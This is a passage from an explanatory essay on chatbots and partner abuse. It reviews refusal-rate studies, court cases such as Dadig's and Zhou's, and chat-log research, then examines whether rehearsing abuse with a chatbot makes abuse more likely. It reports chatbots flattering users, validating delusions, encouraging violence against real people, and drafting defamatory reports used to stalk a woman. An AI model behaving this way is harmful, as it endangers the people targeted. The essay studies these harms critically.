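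Chatbots vary widely in how often they refuse to justify digital abuse. In December 2025 Lyu and colleagues gave six chatbots 1,600 requests each. Each request used a fictional scenario and asked for a message in the abuser's voice explaining why some form of digital abuse was justified. Four chatbots, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek Chat, refused fewer than 1% of the requests, while ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused most.

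The two stricter chatbots were more lenient when the target was an intimate partner. The researchers wrote 300 pairs of requests that differed only in whether the target was a partner or a stranger or acquaintance. One chatbot complied 4.4 times as often when the target was a partner, and the other 10.8 times. The pairs came disproportionately from scenarios in which some chatbot had already complied, so these ratios show the effect of the relationship, not how often the chatbots comply overall. Still, someone looking for a justification would have met more resistance from either chatbot than from most of the forum users Tseng and colleagues studied. Newer models may behave differently.

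The three sources are also merging. Prakash and colleagues note that Google's search engine now includes Gemini and that the discussion site Reddit has its own chatbot. When Refuge tested chatbots, one suggested a forum where the user could find like-minded people.

### Whether chatbots are "markedly more dangerous"

McGlynn and colleagues argue that abuse with a chatbot's help is "markedly more dangerous and harmful" than technology-facilitated abuse as previously understood. Their reasons are that the help is personal, specific and encouraging, and that chatbots can give it on a large scale. They concede that search engines offer similar material, but say that a chatbot provides it faster and fits it to the user's request and follow-up questions.

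There is a strong case that chatbots add little to the instruction abusers could already get. The material was online, people on forums would explain it, and most of the abusers in the New York study had little need of it. Chatbots' advice may also have been poor. Prakash and colleagues put victims' questions about technology-facilitated abuse to four chatbots, two of them built for victims of partner violence, and judged 81% of the answers ineffective, inaccurate or incomplete. An abuser asking similar questions might have got no better answers. But the general-purpose models tested, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, are now old, so poor advice can't be relied on as a safeguard.

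A man can know how to do something and still hesitate, so a chatbot could encourage him even if the information it gave him was already available. Lyu and colleagues make a related argument that earlier theories of how offenders excuse themselves assumed an abuser had to make up his own excuses, whereas a chatbot can now write them on demand.

But infidelity forums already supplied encouragement, ready-made excuses and personalized advice. McGlynn and colleagues' concession is about search engines, and forums are a harder comparison for their claim. A forum even has an advantage over a chatbot for someone who wants reassurance, because it can show him that many other people do what he is considering.

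Chatbots add some things that forums could not easily offer. A forum member is unlikely to play Ruth for Colin at midnight, as many times as he wants, with nobody else watching. Chatbots also reach people who would never have looked for a forum. Colin may already use a chatbot at work, and he can ask about Ruth in the same window.

No one has compared the harm done by abusers who use chatbots with the harm done by similar abusers who do not, so it is not known whether chatbots make abuse more dangerous. The claim that they do is most plausible for people who previously lacked something they needed, such as a former partner who has lost access to the victim's accounts, a stalker fixated on someone he barely knows, or a man too ashamed to post his story. It is least plausible for a man who lives with his partner and already controls her phone, though a chatbot could still help him find the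 words to make her doubt herself, or assure him that he is right to keep checking her phone.

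## What court cases, victims' accounts and chat logs show

Few cases of people using chatbots against a real target are on record, and each came to light because someone revealed the conversation. One man described his chats on a podcast. In another case, OpenAI read a user's messages and told the FBI. A third became public when a victim sued. The evidence consists of guilty pleas, criminal charges, court papers from one side, journalism and a study of chat logs. A guilty plea can establish what a man did to his victims without showing what the chatbot contributed.

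### Encouragement for a man who stalked women from gyms

In March 2026 Brett Dadig, a podcaster from a suburb of Pittsburgh, admitted stalking 11 women in five states between May and November 2025. He pleaded guilty to 11 counts of cyberstalking, interstate stalking and interstate threats (U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Pennsylvania, *Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking*, 2026). He turned up uninvited at women's homes and workplaces, followed them from work, posted their photographs, names and locations, and talked online about breaking their jaws and fingers. Two of the women obtained protection orders, and he violated both. On 21 October 2026 a judge sentenced him to nearly four years in prison (WPXI, *Convicted cyberstalker sentenced to years in prison for harassing women online*, 2026). The sentencing guidelines called for 41 to 51 months.

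According to the December 2025 indictment, quoted in a joint report by Court Watch and 404 Media, Dadig said on his podcast that ChatGPT was his "therapist" and his "best friend". By his account, ChatGPT encouraged him to continue the podcast because it was attracting "haters", and told him that they would bring in money and that their attention proved he mattered. He also said that when he asked where his future wife was, ChatGPT answered that he might meet her at a gym, and that he should keep messaging women and go to places where the "wife type" gathers.

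Almost all of this comes from Dadig. In *Indictment says accused cyberstalker blames ChatGPT for condoning behavior*, Ward writes only that Dadig "claimed" the chatbot had encouraged him. In a line of the indictment quoted by the Pittsburgh news site TribLive, prosecutors likewise described how he took the replies, writing that he "viewed ChatGPT's responses as encouragement to continue his harassing behavior".

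Prosecutors' press releases are blunter. *Whitehall Borough Resident Charged with Cyberstalking, Interstate Stalking and Threats* (2025), from the U.S. Attorney's Office, says Dadig was "relying on advice" from a chatbot when he tried to meet women at gyms. The release about his plea repeats this claim but attributes it only to the indictment, while it says prosecutors also explained the stalking to the court. The plea is therefore good evidence of the stalking, but not of what ChatGPT wrote.

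Dadig had reasons to exaggerate, since he was performing for an audience and the replies flattered him. But he said these things on a podcast while he was still stalking women and faced no charges, so he was not making excuses to a judge.

If Dadig quoted ChatGPT accurately, none of its replies in the published extracts named a victim or suggested a threat. Telling a single man that he might meet someone at a gym is ordinary advice, but it was terrible advice for Dadig, because several Pittsburgh gyms had banned him in the summer of 2024 for harassing women. The extracts do not show whether he had told ChatGPT about the bans, so it may have replied without that crucial information. If he had told it, the reply encouraged him to return to the places where he found his victims.

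Dadig's lawyer, Christopher Capozzi, told the court that Dadig has bipolar disorder. Capozzi said Dadig was severely depressed for much of 2024 and manic in 2025, when he travelled compulsively, overspent and had grandiose ideas, and that he was hospitalised in Florida three times that autumn. Mania could explain much of what he did without any help from a chatbot, and the gym bans show that he was harassing women about a year before the offences he admitted. ChatGPT may have helped to sustain the harassment, but the case gives little reason to think it caused him to start. By his own account, ChatGPT mostly gave him validation, plus some general advice on where to find women.

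### Words used against a partner

In April 2026 a San Francisco woman sued OpenAI under the name Jane Doe. Her allegations, so far unproven, are the most detailed public account of scripting. As Dupré reports in *Woman Sues OpenAI, Saying ChatGPT Unleashed a Vicious Stalker Against Her*, Doe says her former boyfriend began by talking through their 2024 break-up with ChatGPT. By August 2025 he believed he had discovered a cure for sleep apnoea and that powerful people were pursuing him for it. ChatGPT allegedly called him "a level ten in sanity" and described Doe as a manipulator.

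He then allegedly used ChatGPT to produce what the complaint calls "dozens of defamatory quasi-psychological reports" on Doe's mental health, and sent them to her friends, family and professional contacts. He also copied her into frantic emails that had nothing to do with her, and threatened her and her family with violence. Doe says she thought of ending her life to protect her family.

The format of the reports probably matters as much as their content. An employer who gets an angry email from somebody's former boyfriend can guess what it is. A document that looks like a clinical assessment may take longer to recognize as fake, and even a recipient who does so has still read about Doe's supposed symptoms. Writing one convincing fake used to take some skill and patience. If Doe is right, this man produced dozens while he was too unwell to write a coherent email of his own.

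Parts of Doe's account should be easy to check, because the reports went to other people, who can hand them over and say when they arrived. It is harder to establish what ChatGPT told the man in private, and Doe has asked the court to make OpenAI preserve the transcripts. Her account has not been tested in a criminal trial either. Police arrested the man in January 2026, and according to the complaint he faced four felony counts involving bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him incompetent to stand trial, and he went free because of a procedural error. Doe says OpenAI had restored his accounts after an earlier suspension. As of April 2026, the company had suspended them and was reviewing her filing, but had not agreed to her other requests.

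In February 2026, Dupré reported on at least ten cases in which ChatGPT or another chatbot fed a user's fixation on another person, leading to domestic abuse, harassment or stalking. According to C.A. Goldberg, PLLC, a law firm that represents victims of online abuse, the cases included physical violence, murder threats, surveillance, unwanted messages, image-based abuse and obsessive social media posts. In one case, a woman obtained a protection order against her former partner because he was stalking her, and he then posted text written by ChatGPT about the court proceedings.

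The firm calls this a "clear illustration" that ChatGPT was aware of the order and helped him anyway, but the facts it gives show only that the man used ChatGPT to write about the proceedings. He could have described the case without mentioning the order, or said that he was the one who needed protection. The firm was looking for clients who might sue AI companies, so it had an interest in making the stronger claim.

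It also says that some of the people who became violent had no history of domestic violence. If true, this is among the most worrying details in the ten cases, because it would mean that chatbots were involved with people who were not already abusers. But earlier abuse may have gone unreported, and the men in Bellini's perpetrator programmes left plenty out even when a facilitator was asking. A journalist found the ten cases by looking for chatbot involvement, so they show that such things happen but not how often.

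A recording that Futurism obtained is better evidence because it doesn't depend on anyone's account of what was said. Two women who are married to each other are in a car with their young children in the back. One has recently asked for a separation and has been asking her spouse not to fight in front of the children. The spouse, who is driving, takes out a phone and asks ChatGPT's voice mode leading questions about the marriage until the chatbot is berating her wife aloud.

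The chatbot provided both validation and a script. It agreed with the driver, and the wife heard the words directly from what could pass for a neutral third party. Sitting next to the phone did not help her, because the chatbot was answering her spouse's questions. One bad car journey does not establish a pattern of coercive control, but it does show that a chatbot can be used this way without planning, technical skill or secrecy.

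Australian press reports describe people using AI to write another kind of script, a "performance review" of their partner. Managers write performance reviews of employees, so the format puts one partner in charge of grading the other. The practice fits Stark's account of coercive control as a system of rules for everyday life, and it could look like a joke to anyone outside the relationship. Press reports can establish that the practice exists, but not how common it is.

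### Plans to kill

In the spring of 2026 Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida, told ChatGPT that he was going to kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026), a South Korean report based partly on Futurism's coverage, describes messages in which Zhou recorded her hobbies and the places she often went. He wrote that he would wait for her, shoot her if she rejected him, and then kill himself. OpenAI reviewed the conversation and reported him to the FBI, which alerted police in Florida, who arrested him.

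Zhou's former girlfriend confirmed that he was stalking her and gave police screenshots of his threats, according to Москва 24's *ChatGPT передал в ФБР переписку с мужчиной, угрожавшим убить возлюбленнную* (2026). In August 2026 he reached a plea deal on charges of threatening death or injury and of cyberstalking with a credible threat, according to court documents cited in CNN Chile's *Estados Unidos* (2026). He received eight years' probation, with an electronic monitor for two of them.

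Accounts differ on what Zhou used ChatGPT for. Lopez (2026), in *Young Man in Palm Beach Sentenced for Using ChatGPT*, writes that he used it to "orchestrate" a kidnapping, sexual assault and murder, while 박 writes that he confided a plan to murder her. Zhou certainly had a plan, since his messages included a target, a place, a weapon and a sequence of acts. But these reports quote only his messages, not ChatGPT's replies, so it is impossible to tell whether it helped him, argued with him or simply received what he had already decided.

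Zhou told ChatGPT that he had bought a rifle, a handgun and a shotgun and had sent his former girlfriend pictures of guns. His lawyer says he owned no guns. If the lawyer is right, Zhou invented the weapons in his plan, even though he really was threatening her. Anyone reading the chat at the time could not have told which parts were true. The police reached him first, so nobody can know whether he would have carried out the plan.

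James Gates filed a civil suit in November 2026, alleging that his wife had planned a murder. Like Zhou's case, the allegation concerns planning, but it is one spouse's claim about another at the very start of a case, and there is no guilty plea.

### A chatbot that sent strangers to a woman's home

The clearest admitted case of abuse through a persona is that of James Florence, a Massachusetts man who agreed in 2025 to plead guilty to cyberstalking a university professor. During a years-long campaign, he set up chatbots that impersonated her, gave them her address and other personal details, and let them invite strangers to her home.

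Strangers who talked to the chatbots might believe they were real, and the harm came when those strangers turned up at her door. Dadig's case depends on his own account of private chats, but here the chatbot's output was itself the abuse, and prosecutors could present it in court as they would a threatening letter.

### Conversations recorded as they happened

Court papers and news reports quote selected messages, while complete chat logs also include the dull parts and, more usefully, the chatbot's replies. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyses 391,562 messages from 19 people whose chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. All the logs contained signs of delusional thinking. Some participants volunteered after a public call, and others came through a support organisation for people harmed by AI.

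The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for things that users and chatbots did, such as a chatbot claiming to be sentient. They then used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to apply the codes to every message. Because violent thoughts are a sensitive matter, two of the researchers checked all 133 messages that the model had labeled as a user expressing a wish or plan to harm other people. They agreed with the label on 82 of them.

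The chatbots acknowledged the feelings behind those messages in 59.6% of cases. That can be reasonable, and Moore and colleagues cite research suggesting that talking about thoughts of harming others can help a patient. But the chatbots discouraged violence in only 16.7% of cases. They did much better with suicidal thoughts, discouraging self-harm or pointing to outside help in 56.4% of cases.

How often the chatbots encouraged violence is less clear, because the paper gives two figures. Its introduction and one of its charts put the share at a third, while the text of the results gives 17% for cases in which the chatbot encouraged or facilitated violence. Even at 17%, encouragement would have been about as common as discouragement, but the two shares are so close that the 17% may be a slip.

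The paper's example is extreme. A user believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend, and he wanted to kill people who worked there. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back. It told him that if he still wanted to "burn them" after that, he should do so with her at his side, as "retribution incarnate".

These percentages shouldn't be applied to partner abuse, because the targets in the example were strangers at a company and the paper does not give separate results for threats against partners or former partners. All 19 people had come forward because something had gone wrong, so their chatbots' replies were probably worse than average. Most of the conversations (81%) were with GPT-4o, an old model that was notorious for flattering its users. Still, the logs, which let researchers read both sides of the conversations, show that chatbots repeatedly encouraged users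 who sincerely wanted to hurt real people. That makes Dadig's claim about his own chats easier to believe, but does not show that it is true.

Moore and colleagues had to revise their tool many times before it could distinguish roleplay from what users sincerely meant, and it still made mistakes. They also describe a participant who began by using the chatbot to write fiction and ended up believing it was a sentient version of one of the characters. This case shows that a user's relation to a story can change a great deal while the conversation still looks like storytelling, although losing track of what is fiction is different from coming to intend a crime.

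No log study has counted how often people act out the abuse of a real partner. The nearest figure is the roughly 12% for sexual roleplay that McGlynn and colleagues cite from *Consent in Crisis*, a 2024 paper about AI training data. *Consent in Crisis* counted conversations from 2023 and 2024 by people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers keep and share their chats. That offer might have attracted people who wanted sexual content without an account in their own name, and put off anyone with a real victim in mind. The figure is also more than two years old, and there is no equivalent figure for violent roleplay.

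### What the cases have in common

No case described here shows someone practising an act in roleplay and then carrying it out on a target. Dadig carried out his abuse, but the chats he described consisted of advice and praise. Zhou had a target and a detailed plan, but the attack did not take place, and the reports don't describe ChatGPT playing his former girlfriend. Florence had a chatbot that imitated his victim, and he used it to deceive other people.

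This is weaker evidence against rehearsal than it may seem. Doe's friends received the reports and the wife in the car heard the voice, but a victim may never see a rehearsal. If Colin practised his threat on a simulated Ruth and then went to her sister's door, Ruth would know about the threat but not the practice. The practice would come out only if he mentioned it or somebody searched his chats.

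Serious mental illness is also common in these cases. Dadig was manic, a court found Doe's former boyfriend unfit to stand trial, and Moore and colleagues studied people with delusions. In another of Dupré's ten cases, a chatbot reinforced a man's delusion that his mother was spying on him, and he killed her and then himself. Court Watch cites an October 2025 Wired report, based on OpenAI's estimates, that around 560,000 people a week may be sending ChatGPT messages that indicate mania or psychosis. Among that many people, some who are ill and stalking someone will be confiding in a chatbot whether or not it makes them worse.

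People in that state are also easier to notice. They broadcast their chats, write to the company and send strange documents to dozens of people. The man Stark described, who polices his partner's food, clothes and friendships, may be mentally well and has good reason to keep quiet. If he asks a chatbot for a message that will make her feel guilty, the text she receives looks ordinary. Abusers like him are probably more common, but they hardly appear in this evidence.

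| Case | Use of the chatbot | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Brett Dadig | Validation, with some general advice on where to meet women | Strong for the stalking, which he admitted; weak for ChatGPT's part, which comes mostly from his own statements |
| Jane Doe's former boyfriend | Scripting and validation | Allegations in a civil suit, though recipients could confirm the reports |
| Man under a protection order | Scripting | Journalism, summarised by a law firm seeking clients; what he told ChatGPT is unknown |
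| Couple in the car | Validation and scripting, spoken aloud to the target | Strong for that one journey, which is on a recording |
| "Performance reviews" of partners | Scripting | Press reports, with no measure of how common they are |
| Darren Zhou | A plan described to ChatGPT | Strong for the threats, to which he pleaded guilty; unclear whether ChatGPT helped |
| James Gates's wife | Planning | One spouse's allegation in a new civil suit |
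| James Florence | Impersonation | Strong, since he agreed to plead guilty |
| Man who killed his mother | Validation of a delusion | Journalism, summarised by the same law firm; the chatbot's effect is unproven |
| Users in the study by Moore and colleagues | Validation of violent thoughts | Strong for what the chatbots wrote; no separate results for partners |

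## Whether rehearsing abuse makes it more likely

None of the court cases or victims' accounts shows someone rehearsing abuse with a chatbot and then carrying it out, so the view that rehearsal makes abuse more likely rests on research into other kinds of practice, fantasy and anger. McGlynn and colleagues write that simulated abuse can desensitise users as well as give them a rehearsal, but they are describing a risk and did not measure it. The argument has four premises, and it needs all of them:

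1. Practising with a simulated person makes someone better at what he practises, or firmer in his intention to do it.
2. This is true of harmful conduct as well as helpful conduct.
3. The effect carries over from the simulated person to the real target.
4. The practice does not provide enough release, or a good enough substitute, to cancel the effect.

Rehearsal can also make abuse worse without making it more likely. If Colin would have gone to the sister's door anyway, practice might only make his threat more frightening, but if he was undecided, it might lead him to go.

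### Practice with a language model

The experiment closest to Colin's scene at the door taught people to make fewer threats. In *Rehearsal*, Shaikh, Chai and colleagues (2023) built a system in which people argue with a character played by the language model GPT-4 and get feedback on each message. They showed 40 people a short video and a list of strategies for handling conflict, then let half practise on simulated arguments. In the same session, each of the 40 argued by text, in a new scenario, with a researcher who did not know who had practised. The participants knew they were dealing with a real person.

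People who had practised used threats or coercion an average of 1.0 times, compared with 2.9 for those who had not. They appealed to the two sides' needs and concerns 3.0 times, compared with 1.5 for the others. They did not score significantly higher on a quiz about the strategies, so the practice seems to have changed their behaviour more than their knowledge.

This is good evidence that practising with a chatbot can change how someone treats a real person, at least a stranger and at least for a few minutes. But each group had only 20 people and nothing was at stake. The system's design also determined the direction of the change, because its character would reach an agreement only after several cooperative messages. When Shaikh and colleagues simply told GPT-4 to act out a conflict, the character became agreeable too quickly, even if the user had not tried to resolve the conflict. Someone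 who practised threats on that version would have found they worked. Newer models may not become agreeable as quickly.

People improve much less from practice without feedback. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, had 968 American adults comfort chatbot characters facing troubles such as a lost job or a death in the family. Each person had three four-minute conversations. Between conversations, some got no help, while others watched short training videos, had feedback from an AI coach, or had both. Only 2.9% of those who practised without help improved by more than measurement error could explain, compared with 9.0% of those who had the videos, 21.6% with the coach and 26.3% with both. A language model scored the conversations, and the participants were still talking to chatbots at the end, so the trial does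 not show that they became better at comforting people.

Practice without feedback can even make people worse. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, Louie, Shah and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 94 novice counsellors to practise on simulated patients with or without feedback. The group with feedback got better at asking questions and at reflecting back what a patient had said. In the group without feedback, empathy fell by about half a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores are spread).

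Louie and colleagues think the counsellors learned partly from how the simulated patients responded. The patients reacted sceptically to suggestions, and both groups learned to make fewer inappropriate ones. But the patients responded in much the same way to warm and cold remarks, so counsellors with no other feedback had no reason to keep making warm ones.

If that explanation is right, Colin would learn something from the simulated Ruth's reactions even without a coach. Correcting the simulation would make those lessons more accurate, and he could also ask the chatbot how he did. But a realistic simulation might put him off if Ruth called the police in every run. The trials support the premise that practice changes performance, but the change depends heavily on how the simulated person reacts, and none of the participants was practising something cruel.

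### Firming up an intention

By the fourth run, Colin has worked out what to say if Ruth shuts the door. Psychologists call this kind of if-then plan an implementation intention. It links an action to a cue, so that the person acts more or less automatically when the cue appears.

Such plans substantially improve people's success in reaching their goals. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions* cites an earlier review by Gollwitzer and Sheeran, which found an improvement of 0.65 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen person with a plan would do better than a randomly chosen person without one about 68% of the time. The effect looks smaller when researchers measure behaviour objectively. Another review that the paper cites found that, on objective measures, planning improved health behaviour by between 0.14 and 0.37 standard deviations.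 Breitwieser and Reinelt (2026), in *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children*, found an effect of 0.31 across 42 studies.

Plans also tend to work better when people are highly motivated and rehearse them, and both are probably true of Colin. But the research mostly concerns goals that people are happy to tell a researcher about, such as eating better or doing well at school, and its participants already have a goal. It suggests that rehearsing the details would make a man who has decided to confront his former partner more likely to do it. It gives little reason to think that rehearsal would create that wish in someone who did not have it.

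### Violent scripts and violent thoughts

Research on aggression explains how rehearsal could lead to harm through the idea of aggressive scripts. Gilbert and Daffern (2017), in *Aggressive scripts, violent fantasy and violent behavior*, describe these as sequences of events that people store in memory, rehearse and elaborate, and later draw on when they behave aggressively. People typically acquire them in early childhood. According to *When severe violence becomes a script*, a paper about media coverage of mothers who kill their children, a script comes to mind more readily if the person has gone over it recently, often and vividly, and if the present situation resembles the one in the script.

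Colin's midnight scenes meet all these conditions. But in the theory, the person also weighs the script against what he wants and what he believes is acceptable. Most people who imagine hurting someone presumably stop there. A chatbot's approval might affect this judgment, separately from the effect of practice.

Most of the direct evidence comes from prisoners. *Aggressive Script Rehearsal in Adult Offenders* compared the aggressive scripts of 94 men in Australian prisons. Men with a history of more frequent and severe aggression rehearsed their scripts more often and imagined worse things. They also described anticipation and excitement, and their scripts had become more severe over time. *Exploring predictors of aggressive intrusive thoughts and aggressive scripts* cites a study of 131 prisoners in which anger was the most common emotion during rehearsal, and excitement was again more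 likely among men with longer histories of aggression.

This pattern is consistent with rehearsal leading to violence, but violence could also lead to rehearsal. A man who has beaten several people has more violence to remember and may enjoy remembering it. The studies also depend on what prisoners were willing to say about their thoughts.

Violent thoughts are common among people who never act on them. *Psychometric properties of an Arabic translation*, a paper on a questionnaire about violent thoughts, cites a survey in which 68% of American undergraduates said they had ever thought of killing someone. In *Exploring Phenomena of Aggressive Intrusive Thoughts and Aggressive Scripts*, Fernandez (2023) distinguishes deliberate rehearsal from the unwanted thoughts of harming others that often trouble people with obsessive compulsive disorder. The unwanted thoughts can be as frequent as rehearsal,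 but they distress the person who has them, and clinicians generally do not associate them with violence. Someone with the disorder might describe such a thought to a chatbot for reassurance that he is not dangerous.

A person's character could explain both the thoughts and the violence. Eisner, Ribeaud and colleagues (2025), in *Childhood Risk Factors for Violent Ideations in Late Adolescence and Early Adulthood*, analysed data on 1,555 people in Zurich followed since primary school. Boys who were more aggressive between the ages of 7 and 11 had more violent thoughts between 17 and 24. The link was weaker for girls. If childhood aggressiveness also leads to adult violence, then violent thoughts and violent acts would be correlated even if the thoughts had no effect. Violent thoughts became less common between the ages of 17 and 20 in both sexes, so violent thoughts at 17 do not usually escalate.

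### Sexual fantasy and sexual coercion

There is more research on sexual fantasy, but it has the same difficulty establishing cause. *Links between Aggressive Sexual Fantasies and Sexual Coercion* (Birke, Jern and colleagues, 2024) used questionnaires that 3,269 Finnish men had completed in 2006. Men who had more fantasies about hurting someone during sex, or enjoyed them more, also reported committing more sexual coercion. The fantasies had modest simple correlations with how often the men had coerced someone (0.19) and with the range and intensity of what they had done (0.24).

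Birke and colleagues then allowed for other influences, including antisocial behaviour, callousness and childhood abuse. In these models, a man who was one standard deviation higher on aggressive fantasy was about a third of a standard deviation higher on coercion. This figure is larger than the simple correlations partly because the models combine several questions to reduce measurement error. Antisocial behaviour was linked to coercion about as strongly. Birke and colleagues cite other researchers who describe such fantasies as "cognitive try-outs", which is close to the idea of rehearsal.

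The men answered all the questions at the same time, so the study cannot show whether the fantasies came before the coercion. A man may fantasise about something he has already done. Birke and colleagues say more research is needed before anyone can call the fantasies a cause.

If fantasies worked as rehearsals, a man's offences should also resemble what he had imagined, but the evidence is mixed. Birke and colleagues cite a study of convicted men whose offences did resemble their fantasies. But *Validating the Utility of the Wilson Sex Fantasy Questionnaire* compared the fantasies of 37 men who had sexually offended against children with records of their crimes, and none of the correlations remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The sample was small, and such men have reasons to hide their fantasies. *Fantasy Sexual Material Use by People with Attractions to Children*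 cites research suggesting that fantasy and behaviour match more closely in people with a high sex drive, so an average could hide a stronger effect in some people.

### From a simulated person to a real one

Violent video games are the best-studied case of people acting out harm on simulated victims. If any such practice carried over strongly to real life, the large studies of games should have found it. *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play* (Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson, 2020) combined 28 samples, totalling about 21,000 young people, in which researchers had measured gaming first and aggressive behaviour later. The overall correlation was 0.059, so gaming could account for about a third of 1% of the variation in aggression (the square of the correlation).

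The correlation between playing violent games and aggression was only 0.012 in the studies that used the most good research practices, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Longer studies should have found larger effects if the harm built up over time, but they did not. Prescott and colleagues had earlier estimated the correlation at 0.078 and concluded that it was meaningful. Other researchers still hold that violent games cause aggression. *The contagious impact of playing violent video games on aggression* argues that some studies are bound to miss the effect because it is not large. Both sides agree that any effect is small, but they disagree about whether it exists and whether it matters.

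These results are reassuring about fantasy, but they are weaker evidence about rehearsal. A player who shoots invented soldiers usually has no real target and doesn't intend to use what he has practised. Even if games had no effect on the average teenager, the scene at the door could still affect Colin.

*Associations Between Pornography Use Frequency and Intimate Partner Violence Perpetration* followed young couples for two years. How often people used pornography did not predict whether they were later physically or psychologically violent to their partners, although some other studies have found a link. The paper's suggested explanation is that people apply the sexual scripts they learn from pornography to sexual situations but not to the rest of their lives.

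If scripts are tied to situations in this way, practice that closely resembles the real encounter should carry over to it more than a game or a film would. Colin has copied the place, the person and the likely argument. Practising text messages, the most common form of abuse in Bellini's studies, would be closer still, because he would type to Ruth in much the same way as he types to the chatbot. No one has tested whether resemblance increases the effect of rehearsed abuse, but the possibility that it does is the main reason to doubt that the research on games answers the question.

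### Release and substitution

Rehearsal could also make abuse less likely by using up the anger behind it. According to the theory of catharsis, which owes much to Freud, anger builds up like pressure in a closed system, so a man who shouts at a simulated Ruth has less anger left for the real one.

Bushman's *Does Venting Anger Feed or Extinguish the Flame?* (2002) describes an experiment with 600 students that found the opposite. Each student wrote a short essay and got it back with insulting comments, supposedly from another participant. A third then hit a punching bag while thinking about that person and looking at a photograph of their supposed critic. Another third hit the bag while thinking about getting fit. The rest sat quietly for two minutes. All of them then played a reaction game in which they could punish the critic with blasts of noise, choosing the volume and length.

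The students who thought about the critic as they punched were the angriest and the most aggressive. Those who thought about fitness were less aggressive, and those who did nothing were the least aggressive. Bushman calls venting "practicing how to behave aggressively", so the experiment is relevant to harmful practice as well as catharsis. It is probably the best experimental evidence that acting out aggression with a particular person in mind makes someone more aggressive towards that person.

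The experiment had no group that thought about the critic without hitting anything, so brooding, rather than the punching, might have produced most of the effect. The critic was also a stranger, and the students could take revenge within minutes. Colin has had longer to cool down, but his grievance is far more serious.

Later research also goes against catharsis. *A meta-analytic review of anger management activities that increase or decrease arousal* (2024) combined 154 studies with 10,189 participants. Calming activities such as deep breathing and meditation reduced anger and aggression by 0.63 standard deviations. Activities that raise arousal, such as hitting a bag or jogging, had little or no effect on anger overall and sometimes made it worse, according to *It Might Be Time to Rethink How We Handle Anger*, a news report on the review. Smith, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Emotion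 Regulation and Aggression*, found a correlation of 0.33 between aggression and unhelpful ways of managing emotions, such as rumination, across studies of about 250,000 people. The correlation doesn't establish which causes the other, but it is consistent with the experiments.

Putting anger into words can help in some conditions. Kanaya and Kawai (2024), in *Anger is eliminated with the disposal of a paper*, insulted participants much as Bushman did, then had them write down what had happened and what they thought about it. Participants who threw the paper away or shredded it lost their anger, but those who kept it in a file on the desk did not. A chatbot that saves the conversation and draws on it the next night seems more like the file than the shredder, though nobody has tried the experiment with a chatbot.

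Users' reports of relief are weak evidence that rehearsing abuse makes them less likely to commit it. *Why do habitual violent video game players believe in the cathartic effects* argues that players who feel better after a violent game mistake their improved mood for a fall in aggression. Colin could sincerely say that the scenes calm him down and still be no less likely to go to the house.

The substitution argument is better than the catharsis argument because it does not require anger to fall. A man might stay furious but act on it only in the chat. Bushman's experiment cannot rule this out, since every student had to play the game against the critic and none could choose the punching bag instead. The evidence from pornography is conflicting. *Fantasy Sexual Material Use by People with Attractions to Children* cites an argument that non-violent pornography is associated with less sexual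 aggression in the general population, and other research linking pornography to aggression only in men already disposed to it.

According to *When severe violence becomes a script*, Gilbert and Daffern showed that people return to violent scripts because rehearsing them eases bad feelings. That relief could keep a man in the chat, but also keep him rehearsing. For some men this could continue harmlessly for years, while for others every night with the simulation might renew an attachment that would otherwise have faded.

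Whether simulated abuse replaces real abuse probably depends largely on what the user wants. If Colin wants a scene in which Ruth is sorry, the chatbot can give him one, and that may be enough. But if he wants her to come home, the chatbot can't make that happen, and the better he gets at winning the simulated argument, the more reason he may see to try the real one. A chatbot is therefore a more plausible substitute for people who want a fantasy than for people who are rehearsing. A study of people who abuse companion chatbots could help test this, but only if it also measured how they treated the people around them.

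### Roleplay that reduces violence

Programmes for violent men use roleplay to make abuse less likely, so acting out an abusive scene cannot be harmful in itself. The effect of the roleplay depends largely on which part the man plays and what happens when he plays it badly.

Seinfeld, Arroyo-Palacios and colleagues (2018), in *Offenders become the victim in virtual reality*, put 20 men who had committed domestic violence into a virtual scene in which each had a woman's body that moved as he did. A virtual man came into the room, insulted him, threw a telephone to the floor and came closer and closer. If the participant spoke, the virtual man shouted at him to shut up, and if he looked away, the virtual man ordered him to look back. Nineteen men with no history of violence went through the same scene.

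Before and after, the men saw faces for a tenth of a second and named the emotion each one showed. At the start, the offenders were worse than the other men at recognising fear in women's faces and tended to mistake frightened faces for happy ones. Afterwards, the offenders were better at recognising fear in women than they had been, while the other men did about as well as before.

This is encouraging, but Seinfeld and colleagues did not measure whether the men became less violent. They also had no offenders play the abuser, watch from outside or simply take the test twice. Some of the improvement could have come from repeating the test, since the offenders had started with more room to improve.

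*Being the Victim of Intimate Partner Violence in Virtual Reality* compared people who experienced a scene from the victim's body with people who watched it as observers. In interviews afterwards, those in the victim's body tended to describe the scene as more real and more threatening, and to report more intense fear and helplessness. These are impressions of the scene and cannot show how anyone behaved later.

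Roleplay without the technology has its own weaknesses. *Virtual reality for the rehabilitation and prevention of intimate partner violence* points out that it depends on a man's imagination and his willingness to see things from the victim's side, but many men attend only because a court ordered them to. *The Paradox of Interactive Media* warns that people may treat the exercise as a formality if it lacks the details of a real event. A chatbot could easily supply those details.

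A chatbot's suggestion that Colin play Ruth would not be enough, because he could use that role to rehearse too, with no facilitator to stop him. In the experiment by Shaikh and colleagues, the character's resistance and the feedback gave people a reason to abandon threats, which is part of what a facilitator does. If the chatbot provided neither resistance nor feedback, Colin would be left to decide the purpose of the exercise himself.

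### How to test the whole argument

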